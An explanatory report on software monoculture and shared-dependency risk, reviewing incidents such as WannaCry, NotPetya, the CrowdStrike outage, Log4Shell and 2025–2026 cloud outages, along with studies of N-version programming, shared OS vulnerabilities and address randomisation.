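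Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they could have been patched. The NHS's technical agency had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. The agency had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched systems from the worm.

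### When the update is the attack

NotPetya followed six weeks later. It did its worst damage to organisations that had installed an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing tax information. M.E.Doc was on about a million computers, and 80 percent of Ukrainian companies used it, according to Fortune (2017). In an indictment, the US Department of Justice accused officers of Russian military intelligence of adding hidden code to M.E.Doc's updates in April, May and June. The April version sent back data identifying the organisations that had installed it. On 27 June the attackers redirected the update traffic to their own server in France, and for 3 hours and 17 minutes it delivered NotPetya to machines that requested an update.

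Once inside an organisation, NotPetya looked for other machines on the same network. It copied itself to them using login details stolen from users, and it could also use EternalBlue and a second exploit, EternalRomance. Microsoft had patched the flaws behind both exploits in March, but NotPetya could still spread to patched machines with stolen logins. It reached Heritage Valley, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, through a network connection to another infected organisation, about two hours after the first deliveries in Ukraine. It then spread through the hospital system with stolen logins. Staff lost access to the systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week. NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but the attackers could not recover the files even if a victim paid.

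Counts of the machines infected by NotPetya conflict badly. Microsoft (2017) saw more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encounter it and infections in 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives fewer than 20,000 infections worldwide, based on data that Windows machines send to Microsoft. Yet the shipping company Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, its chairman said, according to SecurityWeek. In Fox Business' *Ukraine official*, Dmytro Shymkiv, a Ukrainian official who had once run Microsoft's business there, gave a "guesstimate" that a tenth of all government and business PCs in the country were damaged. Part of the gap may be that Maersk rebuilt everything, infected or not. Microsoft's count is also likely too low, since machines that NotPetya wrecked couldn't send in a report.

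NotPetya had no kill switch. Its delivery through M.E.Doc stopped after three hours, and elsewhere companies protected themselves by disconnecting. Microsoft cut all of Ukraine off from its corporate network after learning that a supplier's device there was infected. Microsoft's security chief, Bret Arsenault, later said they had seconds to decide, according to ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*. A week after the outbreak, Ukrainian police raided M.E.Doc's developer, and the interior minister said they had blocked a second attack from its servers.

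A faulty update can do similar damage without an attacker. CrowdStrike sells a security program, Falcon, that runs deep inside Windows and frequently receives new data on how to recognise attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty data file that made Falcon read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Many crashed again at every restart and couldn't fetch the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft attributed the wide effect on airlines, hospitals and banks to the use of CrowdStrike by companies that run critical services.

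Attackers have since made worms that travel through the tools programmers use to share code. In September 2025, one called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the developer's own packages and published them as new versions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages, out of well over two million in the registry. A second version of the worm followed in November. Shai-Hulud abused the trust that programmers place in one another's updates, so it didn't need a flaw in any of the packages it infected.

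Attackers did something similar in March 2026, when they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that gives a program one gateway to many companies' AI models. A firm might use several models to avoid depending on any one of them, but if it reaches them all through the same gateway, an attacker can collect the keys to all of them in one place.

### Flaws in parts that everyone uses

Log4j is a free component that programs use to keep a record of events. In late 2021, a flaw in some versions, nicknamed Log4Shell, became public. When these versions recorded certain text, they would fetch code from an attacker's server and run it. An attacker could trigger the flaw by typing the right line into a chat box or login form. The flaw existed in products from thousands of suppliers. Developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel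 of US officials and industry experts that investigated the event.

Log4Shell did not cause the catastrophe that would have been expected by the measures of 2003, and the board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. CBS News overstated this finding when it reported that the flaw had not compromised critical infrastructure. The board was only unaware of any significant attack of that kind, and it also found that no authoritative source on exploitation exists, as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*. Many organisations don't record such attacks, and reporting them is largely voluntary. A spy who used Log4Shell to get in and then stayed quiet might never be counted, whereas a worm that encrypts files is hard to miss.

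One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the repair, according to Cybersecurity Dive, or about a year's work for sixteen people. A fixed version of Log4j came out at about the time the flaw became public, but owners first had to find out which of their products contained the component. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The React flaw of December 2025 left less time to patch than Slammer, which struck SQL Server six months after a patch that would have stopped it was released. React is a popular toolkit for building websites, and its Server Components let a site prepare parts of a page on its own server. A single crafted request, with no login, could make an affected server run an attacker's code. The React team announced the flaw and released the patch together on 3 December, and Amazon's security staff reported attempts to exploit it within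 hours.

### Reach, patches and damage

| Event | Exposed | Hit | How fast | Patch beforehand? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Unknown part of 60,000 machines | 1,000 to 6,000 | Thousands overnight | No | Disconnection and repairs |
| Slammer, 2003 | About 88,000, inferred from its growth | At least 75,000 | Over 90% in 10 minutes | Yes, for six months | Lack of further victims |
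| WannaCry, 2017 | Perhaps tens of millions | Hundreds of thousands, possibly 1 to 2 million | 7 hours | Yes, for 59 days | Off switch in the code |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 1 million with M.E.Doc, and networks linked to them | Under 20,000 by Microsoft's count, probably far more | Hours | Only for its two exploits | End of deliveries, disconnection |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Millions of systems | Unknown | Unknown | Released at about the same time | Slow patching, still incomplete |
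| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Falcon machines online during 78 minutes | 8.5 million | 78 minutes | Not applicable | Withdrawal of the file, repair by hand |

Slammer reached most of the machines that were exposed to it, and CrowdStrike's faulty file probably did too, since it went out to every suitable machine that was online. In both cases, the exposed machines were a small share of the world's computers. None of these events came close to disabling most of the machines that ran a dominant product. Roughly a billion computers ran Windows in 2017, so even 2 million WannaCry victims would be 0.2 percent of them.

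WannaCry and NotPetya did far less damage than Windows' market share in 2017 would have suggested, partly because many Windows machines were not exposed to the attacks. According to Microsoft, the two exploits they used did not work on Windows 10. Many older machines had the patch, and many others were behind a firewall. One exploit does work on every machine with the same flaw, as the theory of monoculture holds, but machines with the same product name often don't have the same flaw.

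In two of the six main cases, Slammer and WannaCry, the victims had clearly failed to install a patch that had been out for weeks or months. Log4Shell became a third such case within days of its disclosure. This supports the old advice to patch promptly, and the warning in *CyberInsecurity* that critical operators may be among the slowest to do so. But prompt patching would have done little against NotPetya's use of stolen passwords, and in four of the cases (NotPetya, CrowdStrike, the npm worm and LiteLLM) the harm came through the channel that delivers updates. In those cases, an owner who installed every update immediately was more exposed than one who waited a day. An organisation can't fully protect itself from both dangers with one rule about how fast to update, but it can treat security patches differently from other updates or test each update on a few machines first.

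The number of machines hit is a poor guide to the damage. An FBI official put NotPetya's cost at $10 billion across 300 victims, as Paula Reed Ward reported for TribLive. The origin of that round number is uncertain, and the three victims whose losses appear in the indictment account for only about $900 million of it. But if it is right, the damage would be $50,000 per machine even if NotPetya hit 200,000 machines, ten times Microsoft's count. For the CrowdStrike outage, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion, or about $600 for each of the 8.5 million machines that crashed. Including other companies' losses would raise that figure, but hardly by the factor of eighty needed to match NotPetya.

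The experiences of the NHS trusts and Heritage Valley suggest that the importance of the machines matters more than their number. Comparing NotPetya with CrowdStrike can't prove this, because NotPetya also destroyed data, while the CrowdStrike machines came back intact. Both what the code did and where it ran affected the losses, and half a dozen cases are too few to separate the two effects.

The attackers' own choices and mistakes also kept the losses down. The Morris worm deleted nothing, although experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks. WannaCry contained an off switch that its authors could easily have left out. Kryptos Logic thought that WannaCry could have infected tens of millions of machines without the switch, and that the damage would have been worse still if it had been released before Microsoft's patch. NotPetya's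 makers set out to destroy, but they released it through one country's tax software. Slammer reached nearly all vulnerable machines in ten minutes, and its author could have made it wipe their disks.

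## Is a mixed system safer than a uniform one?

None of the attacks and accidents above disabled more than a small share of the machines that ran a dominant product. Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, asked why in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He still considered monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the argument against them.

His main objection was that computers vary more than the genetically identical potatoes that rotted in Ireland in the 1840s. Two computers with the same version of Windows have different firewalls, antivirus programs, patches and settings. He pointed to the Storm worm, which reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or about 1 percent at most. But Storm is weak evidence for his point, because it spread largely through emails that people had to be tricked into opening, so its reach depended on how many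 of them were fooled. The Slammer worm, which spread without any action by users, infected more than 90 percent of the machines exposed to it.

Schneier also thought the argument understated the burden of variety. A company that runs half its machines on Windows and half on Linux doesn't need twice the staff, but it does need more expertise. He judged one system locked down by experts to be far more secure than two run by people who know each of them less well. This is hard to dispute for a small organisation, but it partly conflicts with his point about potatoes. The differences that protected machines from Storm often arose by accident because the machines were managed separately, and experts who lock down a single system remove many of those differences.

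His remaining objection was that "two is little better than one". South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, while a company has only a few operating systems to choose from. He added that a mixed network may be less secure, because attackers can get in through any of its components. Some uniformity is also unavoidable, since computers need the same protocols and file formats to communicate.

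### The cost of variety

Aucsmith's reply to Geer in *Monoculture* was mostly about money. He argued that companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining their computers, and that many would have to rewrite their own applications for each additional system. He compared them to an airline, which doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. The comparison works for a single company, but an airline can take that risk partly because its passengers can fly with a competitor that uses other aircraft. If all of a country's hospitals run the same software, patients have no such alternative when it fails.

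Aucsmith also argued that computers can share a platform but differ in their firewalls and antivirus programs, just as living things share the same basic chemistry but differ in their defences. This was a good answer in 2003, but the CrowdStrike outage has weakened it because the shared component that failed was security software.

In *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, a message to a firewall mailing list, the security specialist Marcus Ranum (2005) called the whole concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous". He wrote that the cost of administering systems goes "off the chart" as they become more varied, but gave no figures. By 2010 he was also arguing that owners patch at different rates and that some systems are only loosely connected to the rest, according to a blog post by the security research firm Securosis. The blogger found those points shaky but agreed with Ranum's conclusion, arguing that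 companies had become good at restoring hacked systems from backups and that smaller vendors' programs had the same kinds of holes as Microsoft's. A reader replied that most attackers want to use computers or steal from them rather than disable them, and that the danger of monoculture might return in a destructive attack on a country's infrastructure.

*Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports a debate in which Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, put a different objection to Geer. Slammer had slowed the Internet by infecting a tiny fraction of 1 percent of its machines, so Charney thought that preventing a repeat would take millions of operating systems, not two. The numbers partly support his view. With a tenth as many machines to infect, Slammer could still have sent 30 million probes a second, more than half the rate it actually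 reached. But it would have taken roughly half an hour to get there instead of three minutes, and nine tenths of the machines it infected would have escaped.

Uniformity can also make an intrusion easier to detect. Architecture & Governance's *Software Monocultures* points out that when thousands of computers run the same software, one that starts downloading scripts from a suspicious site is easy to spot. This helps against an intruder on one machine, but less if all the machines start misbehaving together.

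### The advice to the US Air Force

Much of the case for uniformity concerns mistakes by the people who run computers, while the 2003 report was mainly about mistakes by the people who write software. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, distinguished these two kinds of mistake when the US Air Force was about to require that all new desktop computers run virtually the same versions of the same programs. The staff of the Air Force's chief information officer asked for a workshop on the security risks. It was held on 30 October 2007, with 18 speakers from universities and industry. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the findings, and Birman and Schneider returned to the subject in a 2009 article.

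They divided attacks by who had introduced the weakness.

| Kind of attack | Source of the weakness | Safer arrangement | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Whoever set up the machine | Uniform | One setup, prepared by experts |
| Technology | Whoever wrote the software | Mixed | Random variation between copies |
| Trust | Whoever designed the network | Uniform, if machines trust one another | Less trust between machines |

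A configuration attack might use an unchanged password or an unnecessary service. If 1,000 machines are set up separately, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake, the chance that all of them are set up correctly is about 1 in 23,000. If experts prepare one setup and copy it to every machine, that chance rises to 99 percent, or higher if they take more care over the one setup than anyone would over a thousand. However, any mistake in that setup is copied to every machine.

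Technology attacks exploit errors in programs. These are the attacks the 2003 report warned about, and a monoculture makes them worse. Trust attacks exploit machines that accept requests from other machines. If the machines in an office trust one another, an attacker who controls any of them can use it to reach the rest. Birman and Schneider thought that variety helps the attacker here, because different machines have different weaknesses and the attacker needs to break into only one.

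They advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktop. They believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind, though they had no data to prove it and suggested that the National Security Agency might. They also expected attackers to turn to the other two kinds once the easy configuration mistakes were gone, so they attached conditions to their advice, which people who cite it in favour of uniformity should mention. The Air Force was to move quickly from Windows XP to Vista, which randomised its memory layout, press its other suppliers to add similar protection, and redesign its networks so that machines trusted one another less. They wrote that the plan carried a serious risk without such steps.

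The benefit also depends on someone managing all the machines together. When WannaCry struck, the NHS had the shared flaw of a monoculture, but each trust patched on its own schedule, without the expert central control that is supposed to compensate for that flaw.

### Does the attacker need one way in or two?

A hospital with a mixed network can be open to attack through any weak component, as Schneier worries, and still suffer less damage because it has a second system. Suppose it has two mail servers, each of which holds all the mail and can run the service alone. An attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any given product.

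If both servers run the same product, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into both and otherwise gets into neither. If they run different products with independent flaws, the chance of success depends on the attacker's aim. A thief who wants to read the mail needs only one server and fails only if he can't break into either. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the thief succeeds 19 percent of the time. A saboteur who wants to stop the mail must break into both, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

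| | Same product | Two independent products | Two products, some flaws shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief, who needs either server | 10% | 19% | 17.3% |
| Saboteur, who needs both | 10% | 1% | 2.7% |

The last column assumes that each product still has a 10 percent risk, but that there is a 2 percent chance of an exploit that works on both.

If an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking each of two products, using both instead of one raises a thief's chance of success from 10 to 19 percent, because the thief needs to break only one. It lowers a saboteur's chance from 10 to 1 percent, because the saboteur must break both. Much of the dispute about monocultures comes from people picturing different attackers. Schneier's remark about the weakest component applies to the thief, and Geer's fear of a cascade that stops a society applies to the saboteur. Even a second product that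 the attacker has a 30 percent chance of breaking helps against sabotage. The saboteur then succeeds 3 percent of the time, but the thief succeeds 37 percent of the time.

Services that must give correct answers, not just keep running, need more than two servers. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) discusses a design with four servers that can outvote any one that gives wrong answers, so an attacker has to control at least two. If the servers run four independent products, each with a 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 5.2 percent, about half the 10 percent risk with four identical servers. But if all four hold the same confidential data, the chance that an attacker gets into at least one of them is 34 percent. An organisation that needs both secrecy and correctness may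 be better off with identical servers.

The fixed 10 percent leaves out one advantage of variety that Garcia and colleagues point out. An attacker needs zero-days to break into fully patched servers, and if the servers run different products, the attacker needs two at the same time. Somebody may discover and patch the first while the attacker is still looking for the second.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

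Airbus put two different programs in the wing-flap controls of its A310. Two processors ran them and compared the results, and the system disconnected if the results differed by too much. The general method is called N-version programming: several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. Its promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

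The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor in an imaginary missile defence system. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their output with that of a program they had good reason to trust.

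Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the published failure rates that, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several in common with others.

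Diversity reduced failures in the experiment, although people often cite the result as proof that diversity doesn't work. A single program failed on 702 of the million tests on average, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If failures were independent, the pair would have failed together on fewer than one. A second version therefore cut the rate of failure by a factor of about 50, far less than the theory predicted. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not mean N-version programming should never be used, and warned that it came from one application, with programs of at most 1,004 lines. After supporters of the method attacked the experiment, Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misstated what it did.

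Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Using the original specification, 23 models each wrote a program in three languages. Of these 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of the million tests, against 115 expected. Changing the language made almost no difference. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs alone and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs, so nearly the same tests must have caused joint failures in all three groups.

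Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. They traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification and thought that none of their common faults came from it. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because neither better programmers nor more of them can repair an ambiguous specification.

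Both experiments measured accidental failures, but an attacker can search for inputs that make programs fail. If two programs fail together on 13 inputs in a million, the attacker needs to find only one of them. However, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily let an attacker break in, and two programs with the same mistake may still need different exploits. The results could therefore overstate or understate how much security a mixed system adds.

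More testing won't settle the question for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that different versions of a program fail independently at the extreme reliability such systems require.

### Flaws that operating systems share

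Most organisations can't commission 27 versions of a program, but they can buy different operating systems. To see how often these share flaws, Garcia and colleagues used the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products that each known vulnerability affects. They took the 1994 to 2011 entries for 11 server operating systems, read the descriptions by hand and removed duplicates and unclear entries, which left 2,270 vulnerabilities. They then counted how many each pair of systems shared.

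| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 | 560 | 265 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (related Unix systems) | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 | 444 | 17 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 | 560 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 | 334 | 0 |

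Windows 2008 shared 84 percent of its flaws with its predecessor, so the new version offered little variety. Systems from different families shared very few flaws. Garcia and colleagues also looked at servers stripped of unneeded applications and open to attack only over the network. On these servers, 180 flaws affected more than one system, but only seven affected four or more. The most widespread flaw, in the code that handles Internet connections, affected six of the 11 systems. It let an attacker disable a machine but not take it over. Three others, each in four systems, were more serious because they let a remote attacker run commands with an administrator's powers.

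This is the best evidence for mixing products, and it partly answers Schneier's doubt about having only two. Two operating systems from unrelated families come close to the independent case in the calculation above, at least for the flaws people have found and recorded.

However, the counts probably understate how often systems share flaws. For one of the flaws listed in four systems, the database also linked to notices from Debian and Red Hat without listing either as affected. A larger gap arises because Garcia and colleagues started from the 2,563 entries, out of more than 44,000, that the database attributed to an operating system. A flaw filed under a separate library or application, as Heartbleed and Log4Shell were, would not appear. They cite a broader count by Rajnovic that included applications, in which 21 percent of 2,356 vulnerabilities affected more than one vendor.

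### Making copies of one program differ

Random variation between copies of one program, such as the stack padding that Forrest's group tried in 1997, could provide some of the benefit of variety without having to run several products. Specialists call such automatic changes *artificial diversity*. The most common form, address space randomisation, is now standard in the major operating systems.

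To exploit a memory error, an attacker usually has to redirect the program to a particular piece of code, which requires knowing the code's address. Without randomisation, the address is the same on every machine with the same version, so the attacker can look it up on their own copy. With randomisation, the operating system loads the program and its libraries at random positions, and an exploit with the wrong address will usually crash the program instead of taking control of it.

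How much this helps depends on the number of possible positions. With 16 random bits, there are 2^16, or 65,536, positions. An attacker who sends an exploit once to each of a million machines would take over about 15 of them and crash the program on the rest. That works very well against a thief but may work poorly against a saboteur, who wants the machines to stop working. Artificial diversity turns break-ins into outages, which Schneider lists as a basic limitation, noting that a military needs working systems in combat.

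If the program restarts after a crash, the attacker can guess again. If it restarts at the same position, each failed guess rules out one possibility, and the attacker needs about 32,768 attempts on average. At 100 attempts a second, that takes about five and a half minutes. Choosing a new position after each crash only doubles the average to 65,536. In 2004, Hovav Shacham and colleagues showed that such guessing could defeat randomisation on the 32-bit computers of the time, whose memory allowed too few positions.

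Current 64-bit computers have room for far more possible positions. With 32 random bits, the same attacker would need about eight months on average and would cause about two billion crashes, which somebody should notice. But the number of positions doesn't matter if the attacker can find out the right one. The operating system normally moves a whole library as a block, so a second flaw that reveals one address in it lets the attacker calculate the others. An attacker exploiting memory errors today therefore often needs two flaws instead of one because of randomisation. That is a worthwhile obstacle, but if both flaws are in the same widely used program, the exploit works on every copy of it.

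Randomisation also does nothing to stop attacks that don't depend on memory layout, a limit Forrest's group had acknowledged for its own method. It would not have stopped Log4Shell, the npm worm or the update that delivered NotPetya.

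## Do cloud platforms concentrate the danger or the defence?

The workshop for the US Air Force recommended that experts prepare one setup and copy it to every desktop. Cloud platforms do much the same for otherwise unrelated organisations. A hospital that moves its mail to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software, no longer relies on its own staff to patch the mail server. It also shares that server's software, and the people who run it, with banks, water utilities and many other organisations worldwide.

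### What the customers share

A cloud company rarely rents a whole server to one customer. A program called a hypervisor divides each server into virtual machines that behave like separate computers, so a hospital's virtual machine may run on the same server as a bank's. The hypervisor has to stop each from reading the other's memory. Customers choose the operating system and programs inside their own virtual machines, and usually have to patch them too.

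Management software assigns each new virtual machine to a server, connects it to the network and tracks it afterwards. An identity system checks who is asking for what. When a nurse signs in, it issues a token, a short digital statement of who she is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens her mailbox without asking for her password again. The bank's staff sign in through the same system. Each token names the user's employer, and code checks that name to keep the bank's staff out of the hospital's mail.

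Customers of a finished service such as Microsoft 365 also share the application and the systems that change it. Many Microsoft services read their settings from one central store, and in July 2022 a faulty update made that store return wrong settings to all of them, as described in Tech Newsday's *Microsoft 365 Outage Was Caused By A Faulty ECS* (2022).

| Layer | Who shares it | What an exploit there could open |
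|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | One customer | That customer's machine |
| Hypervisor | Customers on one server, though other servers run the same program | The neighbours, one server at a time |
| Management software | Customers in one region, sometimes more | The machines it controls |
| Identity system | Practically all customers | Any account for which the attacker can forge a token |
| Updates and settings | Practically all customers | Every service that accepts the changes |

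Cloud companies divide their platforms to keep faults from spreading. A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, usually made up of several zones with separate power supplies. Dividing platforms this way works well against physical damage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had to move their work to other AWS sites after drone strikes hit its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. In October, a faulty underground cable cut the power to one of Google's three London zones. The fault disrupted services for about six hours and affected businesses including Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail, but it did not spread beyond London.

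### How much runs on a few platforms?

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26 percent of the $168 billion market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Oracle and Alibaba came next with 4 percent each. The top three's combined share of 61 percent is no higher than in the previous three years. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends* gives 63 percent for the same quarter of 2025, and 62 and 61 percent for the two years before that. But the market grew by 55 percent in the last year, so the amount of computing that depends on these three companies is rising fast.

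None of the three comes near the 50 percent ceiling proposed in *CyberInsecurity*. But spending shares can understate the dependence. They leave out finished services like Microsoft 365, and a company that buys nothing from AWS may still use a supplier that runs on it.

*Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that 95 percent of British public bodies spent money on the largest cloud platforms in 2023/24, or 99 percent including spending on other companies' software that runs there. These percentages don't measure how heavily each body relies on the cloud, because they count a council that keeps one website there the same as a hospital that keeps everything there.

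### Two long outages

An outage shows how many organisations depend on a platform, but not much about what an intruder could read or change. This is true even of deliberate outages. In July 2024, attackers disrupted Microsoft's cloud for hours by flooding it with traffic, but this gave them no access to customers' accounts.

The AWS failure of October 2025 began when the domain name system (DNS) entry for DynamoDB in northern Virginia lost all its addresses. DynamoDB is a database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services use, and programs find it by looking up its address in DNS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the entry was emptied. One program plans which addresses to publish, and three copies of a second program, in separate zones, apply the plans. One copy, which had fallen far behind, had checked at the start that its plan was newer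 than the one in force. While it worked, another copy applied a much newer plan, which the slow copy then overwrote with its old one. The other copy was deleting outdated plans, so it deleted the old plan and, with it, every address in the entry.

AWS ran three copies so that the work would continue if a zone failed. Here the extra copies caused the problem by colliding with each other, which couldn't have happened with only one.

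Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but by then the management software had lost its connections to the physical servers. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out, and nobody had a procedure for that. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon. The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 pm to 2:20 pm Pacific time the next day. It disabled the messenger Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

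The outage mostly stayed within one region. However, for about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used a certain type of login couldn't run queries on Redshift, a data-analysis service, because it looked up their user groups in Virginia. Some customers elsewhere also couldn't sign in to AWS's control panel. AWS then switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it had fixed it, so the same flaw was evidently present in other regions but hadn't been triggered there. Separate regions are a good defence against a flaw triggered by a coincidence of timing, but they would be a weaker one against an attacker who knew how to trigger it in each region.

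Microsoft's November 2026 outage spread from server to server. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, its mail service. The defect occurred only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, so ordinary Windows machines did not have it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect arrived in a July update, which passed its load tests because Microsoft had tested mainly on servers with fewer processor cores and the problem was worse on servers with more.

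Three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November: some servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams meeting program moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the loss of nearly 14 percent of capacity to an unrelated problem, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. Losing 14 percent of the servers leaves each of the others with about 16 percent more traffic. When one stopped responding, its traffic went to the next, which had the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80 percent were unresponsive, so the rest would have faced at least five times their normal load. *CyberInsecurity* described this weakness of identical spares, but no attacker was involved here.

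Engineers usually fix a bad update by going back to the previous version. Microsoft's tools for doing this couldn't quickly undo a change that was several months old, so its engineers had to write a new update. Meanwhile, waiting traffic crashed servers as they came back online.

Accounts of the outage's length differ. Haranas gives more than 24 hours, while one customer wrote in Redmond (2026), *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, that their mail was out for nearly 18. According to Microsoft's final review, which 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* follows, the impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. Microsoft declared the incident resolved twelve hours later, after clearing the backlog of mail.

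Reports of the outage came from 74 countries and territories within an hour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*. Police departments, schools and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic were among those affected. The consequences depended a lot on whether people had another way to communicate. Britain's Supreme Court received no email, but its online portal and contact forms still worked, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). The outage did more harm at a German theme park hotel, whose email few people would have listed as critical infrastructure. It blocked the hotel's chlorine warnings and 15 guests were injured, according to Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*.

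*Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that losing a vital service to a company's error can harm people as much as a government-ordered Internet shutdown. The German case makes that easier to believe, although most of its known effects were delays.

### Did three rival chatbots fail together?

The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had gone down on the same day for the same reason. If so, a customer who paid for all three as a precaution would still have had no working chatbot. The claim should count as unconfirmed unless the three companies' own incident records show a common cause. Haranas's December list of the year's ten biggest cloud outages includes several Claude failures in August but no joint failure of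 the three. Chatbots can also fail on the same day without sharing a platform, for instance if one breaks and its users overload the others.

The November outage is better evidence of shared dependence, though of a milder kind. ChatGPT and Claude had trouble at the same time, but only with their connectors to Microsoft 365, which they use to read a customer's mail and files. For someone who uses a chatbot mainly to answer mail, losing the connector may be nearly as bad as losing the chatbot.

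### One team that patches for everyone

The case for the cloud is that providers can patch faster than most of their customers would. Suppose a thousand hospitals each run their own mail server and take 30 days on average to install a patch. Their total exposure after the patch appears is 30,000 hospital-days. If they all use one cloud service whose engineers install the patch in six hours, the total is 250 hospital-days, or 120 times less. Worms and ransomware that exploited flaws for which patches already existed would have infected far fewer such customers. This is probably the most important consideration for an organisation without its own security specialists, because it is much more likely to be attacked by a criminal with a known exploit than by a spy with a zero-day.

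Central patching doesn't help until the company knows about the flaw. An attacker who finds it first can use it on all thousand hospitals without having to locate a thousand servers or get past a thousand firewalls.

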